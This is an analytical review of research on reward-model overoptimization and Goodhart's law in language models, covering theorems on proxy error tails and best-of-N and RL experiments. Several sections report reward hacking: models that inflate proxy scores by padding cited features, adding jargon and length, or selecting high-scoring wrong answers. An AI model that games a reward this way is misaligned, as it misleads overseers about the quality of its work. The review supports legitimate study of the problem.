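In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the usual KL penalty protects a language model from errors in the proxy reward. They consider how the error and the true reward are distributed over texts that the model generates before reinforcement learning. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence, but achieve essentially no more true reward than the starting model.

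These policies make a very rare kind of text slightly less rare. With the power-law error from the table, an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces such an answer once in 1,000 tries gains about 10 units of average proxy reward at a KL divergence of about 0.02. If it instead produces an error of a million once in 100,000 tries, it gains the same 10 units at a divergence of about 0.0003. Under the first policy, 999 in 1,000 answers are the same as before. The average true reward barely changes, but the theorem does not establish how bad the remaining answer is for the person who receives it.

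By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent and true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They find the same contrast when, instead of training a policy, one keeps only texts whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold.

The first theorem shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty would more likely increase proxy reward and divergence together, in which case the true reward could still rise. Best-of-N is also less exposed to this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, a 2026 paper, proves that the proxy reward of best-of-N can grow no faster than a power of log N for a broad class of tails, which includes some heavy tails but not power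 laws. For these tails, best-of-N therefore cannot reach an enormous proxy reward at a tiny divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores either. Producing the search's best string 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and no search can cover every string.

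"Catastrophe" is an odd word for a return to the starting level, since nobody is worse off than before the optimization, apart from the wasted effort. A company could read the theorem as reassurance that even very strong optimization does no harm. The word fits better if the starting level is itself bad. If the start is a raw pretrained model that will help with anything, and training was supposed to make it safe, then a return to that level means the safety training achieved nothing. In most other settings, the theorem describes a true reward that falls all the way from its peak to the baseline, but not below it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for an expected goal that falls toward minus infinity. That would be far worse, but it cannot happen while the error is independent of the true reward.

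### Errors that favor bad answers

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. A rater may judge ordinary answers well but badly misjudge a manipulative one because it is manipulative. In that case, even normally distributed errors can make outcomes worse than the baseline.

Suppose 99 percent of candidate answers have a true reward of 1, and the proxy scores them with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The other 1 percent are bad answers with a true reward of −1, and their error has a standard deviation of 3. The proxy is unbiased for both kinds. Without selection, the mean true reward is 0.98. Among answers that score at least 4, about a quarter are bad and the mean is 0.47. Among those that score at least 6, more than 99 percent are bad and the mean is close to −1. Milder selection, at a threshold of 1, slightly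 reduces the share of bad answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version. In their example, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls to minus infinity. Checking that the proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad answers would therefore not reveal the problem.

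They also simulate a recommender system whose users get hooked on whatever they have already watched. The proxy underestimates this effect, and its correlation with the true satisfaction score is 0.8. Among 100,000 sampled settings of the algorithm, the one with the best proxy score has a true score of 986, about 98% lower than the 56,539 of the best available setting. Whether this is also harm below baseline depends on how well a typical setting does.

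Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and can be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with selection, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates goes to zero. They call this benign. If the error varies more, the expected goal can fall. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the expected goal falls by 0.25 for each extra unit of proxy score. But that proxy is negatively correlated with the goal before any selection, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it a proxy.

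In the second case, the goal is always positive and averages 1, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection drives the expected goal to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a heavy tail is not a reliable measure of danger once errors and goals are linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases like this, in which the goal falls to its minimum. By that definition, the earlier power-law results are weak, because the goal only returns to its starting level.

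### Candidates within a task, or tasks

All of these theorems can apply to a single prompt x if the draw is a candidate answer to x. The change in expected true reward is then the per-instance effect Δ(x, k), which averages only over the chatbot's own randomness. If a theorem proves that the expected true reward returns to its starting value, then optimization in the end has no average effect on the true reward of answers to that prompt.

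The mathematics is the same if the draw is an answer to a randomly chosen prompt, but best-of-N no longer fits the model because it chooses only among answers to the prompt a user has asked. An error that raises every score on one prompt by 5 units would make pooled scores look noisy, but by Wahi's argument it would not change which answer best-of-N chooses.

Pooling can also hide heavy tails. If errors are light-tailed on almost every prompt but heavy-tailed on one in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 texts on varied subjects will probably contain no answer to a heavy-tailed prompt, so its errors will look light-tailed.

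### How much a proxy must convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy draw the true reward, the environment and the proxy at random. A very capable agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They study the expected true reward over all of these draws, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

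They compare this value with two others. One is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and achieves nothing, but it also does little damage. The other is the expected true reward from competently optimizing an unrelated goal, which they argue is typically much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two values.

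Their main theorem states how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward for the average to reach that threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the value of optimizing an unrelated goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

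Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which each outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, the threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. One can then sort the outcomes into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. That takes at least 2.3 bits per group on average, or 2.3 million bits in all.

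The factor of a million comes entirely from averaging over environments. In any one environment only one group matters, and about 6.6 bits are enough to identify a safe outcome in it. A proxy that gets that group right and all the others wrong would work perfectly there. With too few bits, the average must be low, but a particular designer may still happen to choose a proxy that works.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so an agent that knows one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Real preferences are not like this, since someone who wants the power grid to stay up wants that in a vast number of slightly different futures. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues group similar outcomes into cells, with perfect generalization within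 a cell and none between cells. They argue that the number of bits would still be prohibitive for a coding agent that runs a power grid, because specifying one outcome could take terabytes and a cell might be no easier to attain than a single outcome.

That second step is doubtful because it assumes that all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments. If a cell such as "the grid keeps running as it does now" is attainable in nearly every environment, the attainability factor drops to about 1, and in the toy case the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The size of D is also questionable. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if the chance that a random outcome is safe is about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The theorem states precisely what must be true for specification to be hopeless, but it does not show that the real world meets those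 conditions.

### Light optimization in the same model

The bound applies to an agent that optimizes fully. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent starts from the policies that look best without any information, and a KL penalty keeps it close to them. For any information budget, however small, some proxy within that budget, optimized at some level of pressure, yields a higher expected true reward than the starting policies. This requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

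The proof constructs the proxy by scaling the true reward down to a very small size and adding random noise. A small amount of optimization toward this proxy improves the true reward on average, because the noise has no preferred direction and the scaled-down reward still favors better outcomes.

Goldilocks' Law describes the average over proxies made in a given way, and it gives almost no assurance about the one proxy that a designer ends up with. Suppose there are 100 policies, each leading to its own outcome, and each outcome is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the proxy is 0.01 times the true reward plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, it carries less than 0.002 bits of information about the true reward. Light optimization then raises the true reward on average across proxies, as the law predicts, but lowers it for about 48 percent of them.

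### Judging the design process

Marklund and colleagues make this feature explicit in a second paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026. They call their notion of catastrophe ex ante, meaning that it applies before the outcome is known. The performance they measure "pertains to the agent design process", not to the particular policy that process produces. The environment's dynamics, its current state, the true reward and the agent's policy are all drawn at random.

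The probabilities express the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's. Part of it is ordinary ignorance about the world. The paper calls the rest specification uncertainty, meaning that a designer who could in principle write down her preferences as a computer program does not know, before starting, which program it would be. In the paper's model, all the uncertainty about the true reward is specification uncertainty.

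The November paper also replaces both reference values. Marklund and colleagues drop the value of optimizing an unrelated goal, because it is not obvious what an agent with such a goal would do in a given environment, or whether the result would be a catastrophe. They replace it with the orthogonal value, the expected true reward of a very simple random course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The upper reference is now the baseline value, the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. In the video game Minecraft, the baseline value might be that of a city that players have spent years building, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks. A robot that knocks over a vase brings performance below the baseline value, but nowhere near the orthogonal value.

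Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it has fallen below the baseline value by at least a fraction η of the distance from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In one example, an agent moves around a grid with a good spot and a bad spot. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 at about 3.9 or below.

Since performance is an average, the label can misdescribe individual outcomes in both directions. Returns in this grid lie between −10 and 10. Suppose one design process yields an agent with a return of 9 four times in five and −9 otherwise. Its performance is 5.4, well above 3.9, yet one agent in five does far worse than the orthogonal value. Another process that yields a return of 3.8 every time is catastrophic to degree 0.5, though it never produces an outcome near −9.

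### From an average to a share of cases

If the possible rewards have a known range, an average does put a limit on how many single draws can go well. Let the true reward lie between −1 and 1, let μ be its average, and let q be the share of draws that fall below some level c. The draws in that share are worth at least −1 each, and the rest are worth at least c. So

μ ≥ −q + c × (1 − q), which gives q ≥ (c − μ) / (c + 1)

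If draws average 0.05 and the level is 0.5, at least 0.45 / 1.5 = 30 percent of draws fall below the level. The share is exactly 30 percent when those draws are worth −1, the worst possible value, and the other 70 percent are worth 0.5, which is acceptable. The share could also be 100 percent with no extreme draws, if every draw is worth exactly 0.05.

For the March theorem, this means that the average must be well below the safety threshold to guarantee that many draws are unsafe. If the threshold is 0.5 and the average is 0.49, the guaranteed share of draws below the threshold is under 1 percent. In the toy case, a designer who supplies only a tenth of the 2.3 million bits can reach an average of at most about 0.11. Since every outcome there is worth 0 or 1, at least 89 percent of draws are unsafe. These percentages are shares of possible situations, weighted by a prior, rather than shares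 of users or prompts, and the designer will face only one of those situations.

The same reasoning applies to per-instance effects. If no prompt can lose more than 5 units and the average effect is −0.2, at least 4 percent of prompts get worse. If losses have no limit, that share could be arbitrarily small. Likewise, if no prompt can gain more than 1 unit and the average effect is +0.4, at least 40 percent of prompts improve.

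Knowing the spread as well as the average makes it possible to limit how often a single draw turns out badly. In the first chatbot example, candidates that score 4 have a mean true reward of 2 and a variance of 0.5. For any distribution with that mean and variance, at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 2²), or about 11 percent, of draws can be worth zero or less. The much smaller figure of 0.2 percent relies on everything being normally distributed, which is not the case when errors are heavy-tailed.

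## Language-model experiments that report an average over prompts

Much of the evidence on overoptimization in language models comes from curves that plot a gold reward against optimization pressure. Each point on a curve is the mean gold reward across a model's optimized answers to hundreds or thousands of prompts. Gao and colleagues established this design in 2022, and many later experiments are variations on it.

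### The original scaling curves

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. They trained the proxies on nine-tenths of these comparisons and held back the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the PPO runs used no KL penalty.

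Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. Measured in KL divergence, the return comes at four times the peak value for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues think the reinforcement-learning formula fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

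They found these formulas by trial and did not derive them from a theory. But the best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

The coefficients also change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer can predict how high the average will peak with a larger one. Larger proxies have a smaller b, which means less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

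Gao and colleagues point out that the signal-plus-noise formula cannot explain the decline, because it predicts that the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that the scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

### What each point averages

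For best-of-N, the averaging starts within a single prompt. Gao and colleagues sample a large pool of answers and estimate the expected gold score of the winner, the answer with the highest proxy score, for every N up to the pool's size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the same estimator, which sorts a prompt's answers by proxy score and averages the winner's gold score over every possible subset of N answers. The results are then averaged over all prompts. So anyone who uses this method computes a separate curve for each prompt before publishing the mean.

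Those separate curves are rough at high N. In a pool of P answers, the one with the highest proxy score is selected in a fraction N/P of the subsets, so when N equals P, the value for a prompt is the gold score of that one answer.

Gao and colleagues print the winning answers for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy score never falls as N grows, but the gold score moves up and down:

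| N | Winning answer | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.55 |

According to their caption, single questions do not follow as clean a trend as the average. Some of this variation is chance, since each row gives only one answer. The gold model also scores "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge", so even a proxy that matched the gold score perfectly would rank a wrong answer above the right one.

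The riddle also shows why each prompt needs its own baseline. The tornado answer scores below zero, which is the starting model's mean over all prompts, but above the unselected answer about mussels. Whether it counts as harm depends on the starting model's mean score on this riddle, and a single answer is not enough to determine that mean.

Some results also average over random seeds. In the chart comparing the proxies' validation loss with the gold score at N = 1,000, for example, most points are means over several seeds.

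The KL divergence on the horizontal axis can also be an average. In best-of-N, the formula for KL divergence depends only on N, so every prompt is at the same d. Reinforcement learning changes the model's answers to some prompts much more than to others, so the axis shows the mean KL divergence over prompts. Suppose two prompts both follow the reinforcement-learning formula with a = 1 and b = 0.5. If both are at a KL divergence of 30, each has gained 0.82. If one is at 5 and the other at 55, the mean is still 30, but the first prompt is near its peak with a gain of 1.34 and the second is back at its starting level, so the mean gain is 0.66.

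The units on this axis also differ between papers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) averages the difference in log probability over tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. A value of 0.01 on that scale corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3 for a 300-token answer.

### Two prompts behind one curve

Suppose two prompts follow the best-of-N formula exactly, each measured from its own starting level. Both have a = 1, but b is 0.2 for prompt A and 0.6 for prompt B, so the proxy is more misleading on B.

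| d | N (approximate) | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 | +0.94 | +0.31 | +0.63 |
| 1.67 | 43 | +1.11 | 0 | +0.56 |
| 2 | 148 | +1.20 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | +1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |

The mean peaks at d = 1.25 and falls to +0.4 at d = 2, where prompt A is still above baseline but prompt B is already below it. A paper reporting the mean would describe this as overoptimization that still leaves the model better than it started. At d = 2.5 the mean is back at zero, as if optimization had achieved nothing, but A is at its best and B has lost as much as A has gained.

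The mean of the two curves is d × (1 − 0.4d), which has the same form as each of them. This holds for any number of prompts, because averaging expressions of the form d × (a − b × d) at the same d gives another expression of that form, with the average a and the average b. A good fit is therefore no evidence that prompts behave alike. Two prompts that both have b = 0.4 would produce the same mean curve as A and B, and 99 prompts with b = 0.384 and one with b = 2 would produce nearly the same curve. At d = 2, that one prompt would have lost 6 units, while the others would each have gained about 0.46.

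Nor does each prompt have to follow the formula. Many irregular curves like the riddle's can average out to a smooth one.

If the published curve, averaged over a fixed set of prompts, is lower at N = 148 than at N = 12, the score on at least one prompt must have fallen between those two levels. In the example, the score fell on prompt B and rose on prompt A. But this is a drop from the score at N = 12, and the mean alone cannot show whether any prompt ended up below its starting score.

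### Ensembles and the average

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and tested a remedy. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. In many runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts and PPO for 3,000 steps.

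The remedy was to train five proxies with different random seeds and combine their scores. One method takes the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. With best-of-N, neither method showed any overoptimization. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 75 percent higher than the average for single proxies. With PPO, both methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its performance considerably.

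These findings describe the average curve, but Coste and colleagues also compare the final gold scores prompt by prompt. In the same noisy best-of-N setting, the ensembles' answers beat a single proxy's on only about 58 percent of prompts, so a large gain in the mean can evidently occur with a modest majority of wins. This comparison is between two ways of optimizing and does not show how many prompts got worse answers than the starting model gave.

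Their standard deviations show the spread across seeds and reward models. That spread matters because the main curve for single proxies is a mean over five that behave differently. When Coste and colleagues plot the five separately, the proxy with the highest validation loss shows no overoptimization, while others with lower losses do show it.

Coste and colleagues also print answers to a few prompts. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the model trained on a single proxy names the right airport, then repeats that it is "a major hub for a variety of airlines" until the answer ends. The model trained with the disagreement penalty writes a more varied answer but places the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Coste and colleagues count the answers from their conservative methods as strong. Their gold model's scores probably don't reflect factual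 errors of this kind, so "no overoptimization" here means none that the gold model can detect.

### Later best-of-N studies

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scaled up the design. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory limits the average gain to approximately

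σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p reflects how far data from one prompt carries over to others. Once K exceeds log(pM), a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 41 percent.

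A law of this form explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results that Aouad and colleagues measured. As with the two prompts above, the law is fitted to averages, because they define both the reward and the KL budget as means over prompts. Their theory also does not allow for a prompt like B. It models a prompt as a random selection from one universe of answers whose rewards all follow the same normal distribution, so prompts differ only by chance.

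Other studies use a win rate instead of the gold score. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) drew 128 answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used three sets of prompts, each with 805 to 1,000 prompts, and five proxies, with a separate reward model as the judge. One baseline is a randomly chosen answer, so the results compare best-of-128 directly with the starting model.

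In 14 of the 15 combinations, the best-of-128 answer beat the random answer more often than it lost. On general instructions, the random answer won between 3 and 30 percent of the time, depending on the proxy. The exception was the SHP-Large proxy on prompts that test harmlessness, where the random answer won 52.7 percent of the time. On those prompts, the proxy's rankings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's. This result is weak evidence that selection did harm on average, because it was the most extreme of 15 and the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 1.6 points with 1,000 prompts.

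It is also hard to tell from the win rates how often selection does harm. If selection had no effect on a prompt, the random answer would win half the time. A win rate of 30 percent for the random answer could mean that it has a 30 percent chance of winning on every prompt, in which case selection helps everywhere. It could also mean that the random answer always wins on 30 percent of prompts, where selection does harm, and always loses on the rest.

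In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used problems with checkable answers, so their gold reward is whether the answer is correct. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them.

| Problems | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
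| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues reduced these losses by lowering the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical answers. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1 percent.

Accuracy on a problem must lie between 0 and 1, so these averages limit what can have happened on individual problems. On at least 15.6 percent of the BigBench-Hard problems, the model must have become less likely to answer correctly than it was at the best N. The losses in the table are all measured from the peak, so they do not by themselves show that accuracy fell below the baseline.

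Yu and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval for each accuracy, based on three bootstrap runs. These intervals reflect how much the mean would change with different answers to the same problems, but not how much the problems differ. The 3-point drop on MATH-500 is a net loss of 15 problems. If we treat each problem as right or wrong, the model might have lost 15 and gained none, or lost 65 and gained 50. In the first case the decline is very unlikely to be chance, but in the second it could easily be due to which 500 problems were in the test. So the spread across prompts matters even to someone who only cares about the average.

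The paper does include a few individual cases. For one arithmetic problem about laundry, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer highest out of 1,000, so best-of-1,000 would fail on that problem with this set of answers. Whether selection made the result worse depends on how often an answer drawn without selection is correct.

### Later training studies

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested whether the decline appears without a separate reward model to exploit. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found consistent overoptimization at different KL budgets, so the problem persists without a separate proxy. The finding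 is again a trend against an averaged KL divergence, and it does not establish which prompts are responsible.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a run trained on medical questions and tested on a different medical benchmark, the gold score rose to a peak of 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score reached 72 percent. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The paper's summary figures also average over training steps. The medical run's gold score of 28.2 percent is a mean over steps 400 to 600, 3 points below the peak.

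Huang, Xia and colleagues tested language models on two chatbot benchmarks before and after training them with several reinforcement-learning methods. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE++ raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.8 to 26.4 percent. It lowered the model's mean score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer, from 6.4 to 6.3, though a difference that small may be noise. The MT-Bench mean fell further, from 6.9 to 6.5, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward model that received extra inputs it had not learned to use. That model's AlpacaEval win rate still rose, from 22.6 to 27.4 percent. Whether that training did harm on average depends on the benchmark, and the two benchmarks differ in prompts and scoring.

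Two papers from autumn 2026 report an average true reward that clearly ends below its starting value. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learns to explain decisions by citing the features that caused them. The true reward is an exact check of these explanations, but the model trains on degraded versions of that check. One version tests only whether the cited features are enough to produce the decision. Under this version, the model learned to pad its list, in one case citing eight features when three were responsible. After 150 training steps, the average proxy reward on 96 held-out items was 0.940, while the average true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

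The average reward fell below baseline, but the same average could come from very different distributions of losses. If each item's reward lies between 0 and 1, reward must have fallen on at least 7 of the 96 items. The loss could be almost total on those 7, or 0.064 on every item.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) narrows the possibilities much further because it counts the changes in each direction. Its model was trained on legal questions with a reward that drifted away from accuracy. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

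Those counts give both the average effect and an estimate of the prevalence of harm, about 44 percent of questions. Some answers may have changed at random, but if training had made no difference, about as many would have improved as got worse. Here the average alone would have led to nearly the same conclusion, because when each answer is either right or wrong, a fall of 43 points requires at least 43 percent of answers to get worse. Counting the changes matters more when the average moves only a little, as on MATH-500.

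### What the studies report

The table describes each study's main results. "Spread across prompts" means any measure of how much the effect varied between prompts, not a confidence interval for the mean.

| Study | What the main results average over | Spread across prompts | Decline below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | answers, prompts, sometimes seeds | no, but one riddle as an example | predicted by the formulas well past the peak |
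| Coste and colleagues | answers, 1,000 prompts, proxies or training seeds | no, but win rates between methods | results describe a drop from the peak |
| Rafailov and colleagues | trends at each KL budget | no | results describe overoptimization |
| Ichihara and colleagues | 805 to 1,000 prompts, as win rates | no | in 1 of 15 settings, within noise |
| Yu and colleagues | problems and three bootstrap runs | no, but a few problems as examples | results describe a drop from the peak |
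| Aouad and colleagues | answers and 1,000 prompts | no | theory gives a ceiling on gains |
| *Rubric Dropout* | benchmark prompts and training steps | no | results describe a drop from the peak |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | benchmark prompts | no | on one benchmark for some methods |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | 96 items | no | yes, by 0.064 |
| *Better Call Reward* | 320 questions | yes, as counts of changes | yes, by 43 points |

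General statements about overoptimization often go further than this evidence. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), takes the scaling laws to mean that too much training on a flawed scoring system will eventually lower a model's actual quality. The experiments show that this happens on average for many proxies and prompt sets, but not that it must happen for every flawed proxy. One of the five proxies that Coste and colleagues plotted separately showed no decline over the range they tested. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that an imperfect reward model can lead to either steady improvement or reward hacking, depending on how the highest scores of correct answers compare with those of incorrect ones.

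## Experiments and analyses that look at prompts separately

A few studies go beyond the average over all prompts, either by comparing groups of prompts or by working out mathematically what happens on a single prompt. The findings of two of them seem to conflict on whether selecting the highest-scoring answer causes harm on easy prompts or on hard ones.

### Easy and hard questions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, drew ten answers from a model to each MATH-500 question and sorted the questions by how many of those answers were correct. Level 1, the easiest, holds the questions the model got right nine or ten times, and level 5 holds those it got right once or never. They then compared best-of-N with majority voting, which ignores the reward model and returns the most common final answer. With 32 samples per question, best-of-N did worse than majority voting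 on easy questions and better on hard ones.

Another version of the experiment used 128 samples, a 3-billion-parameter model and two kinds of reward model. An outcome model scores a whole solution, and a process model scores its steps. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Level | Questions | Majority voting | Best-of-128, outcome model | Best-of-128, process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
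| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

Overall, the process model trails majority voting by 3.2 points, or 16 questions, but larger differences at individual levels partly cancel out in that total. The process model answered 17 fewer questions correctly at level 1 and 23 fewer at level 2, but 22 more at level 5. Five repeated runs of best-of-N with this reward model scored between 61 and 70 percent on MATH, so the overall deficit could be noise. The 28-point gap at level 2 is much harder to explain as noise.

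The pattern makes sense given how each method treats rare answers. Suppose 95 percent of a model's answers to an easy question are right. Among 128 samples, about six will be wrong. Majority voting ignores them, but best-of-N returns one of them whenever the reward model scores it above every right answer. Li and colleagues found that reward models are especially prone to this error when the wrong answer is rare. On most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. On a hard question, the right answer is the rare one, so majority voting discards it, while best-of-N may still select it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) similarly explains that a weaker model keeps gaining from larger N after a stronger one has stopped because a small batch from the weaker model may contain no right answer.

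Majority voting uses the same 128 samples, though, whereas the per-instance effect compares best-of-N with a single unselected answer. Compared with a single answer, selection did well on average. One answer from this model is right on 46 percent of MATH questions, and the answer a reward model picks from 32 is right on 61 to 65 percent, depending on the reward model. At level 5, single answers were right at most 10 percent of the time in the samples used for sorting, and the answers picked by both reward models were right more often.

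At level 1 the result depends on the reward model. Single answers there were right at least 90 percent of the time, while best-of-128 with the process model was right 88.3 percent of the time. A method that helps on average therefore appears to do worse than a single answer on the easiest third of the questions. The size of the loss is uncertain, because best-of-128 was wrong on 19 of the 163 questions and a single answer might have been wrong on anywhere from none to 16. Sorting questions by ten answers each also overstates single-answer accuracy in the easiest group, because a question that the model solves 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of landing in level 1 by luck.

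Li and colleagues also used the dataset's difficulty ratings, which don't depend on the model or on this kind of luck. Majority voting scored 93 percent on the easiest level, compared with 79 percent for the process model, but 37 percent on the hardest, compared with 46 percent. Their description of the weakness on easy questions as prevalent across datasets is a little strong, because the process model didn't trail majority voting at any level on the harder benchmark OlympiadBench, and on GSM8K it trailed only at level 1, by about 5 questions in 356.

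As part of their remedy, they skip the reward model on prompts where all the samples agree. On other prompts, they add up the scores of samples that reach the same final answer. With the process model, the full method raised accuracy on MATH from 61 to 76 percent.

### More right answers and more false acceptances

Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-N becomes less reliable on hard prompts as N grows. In their experiment, a 270-million-parameter model is meant to continue the opening of a film review positively. A sentiment classifier supplies the gold reward, and an answer with a gold score below zero is unacceptable. Their reward model learns from raters who can reject both answers, so a score above zero also marks an answer as acceptable.

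In one experiment, the number of false acceptances, cases in which the proxy scores the selected answer above zero but the gold reward is below zero, rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. But the mean gold reward also rose, so the experiment does not show a decline in true reward. It also doesn't separate hard prompts from easy ones. The claim about hard prompts rests on a theoretical argument about one prompt to which the model rarely gives an acceptable answer.

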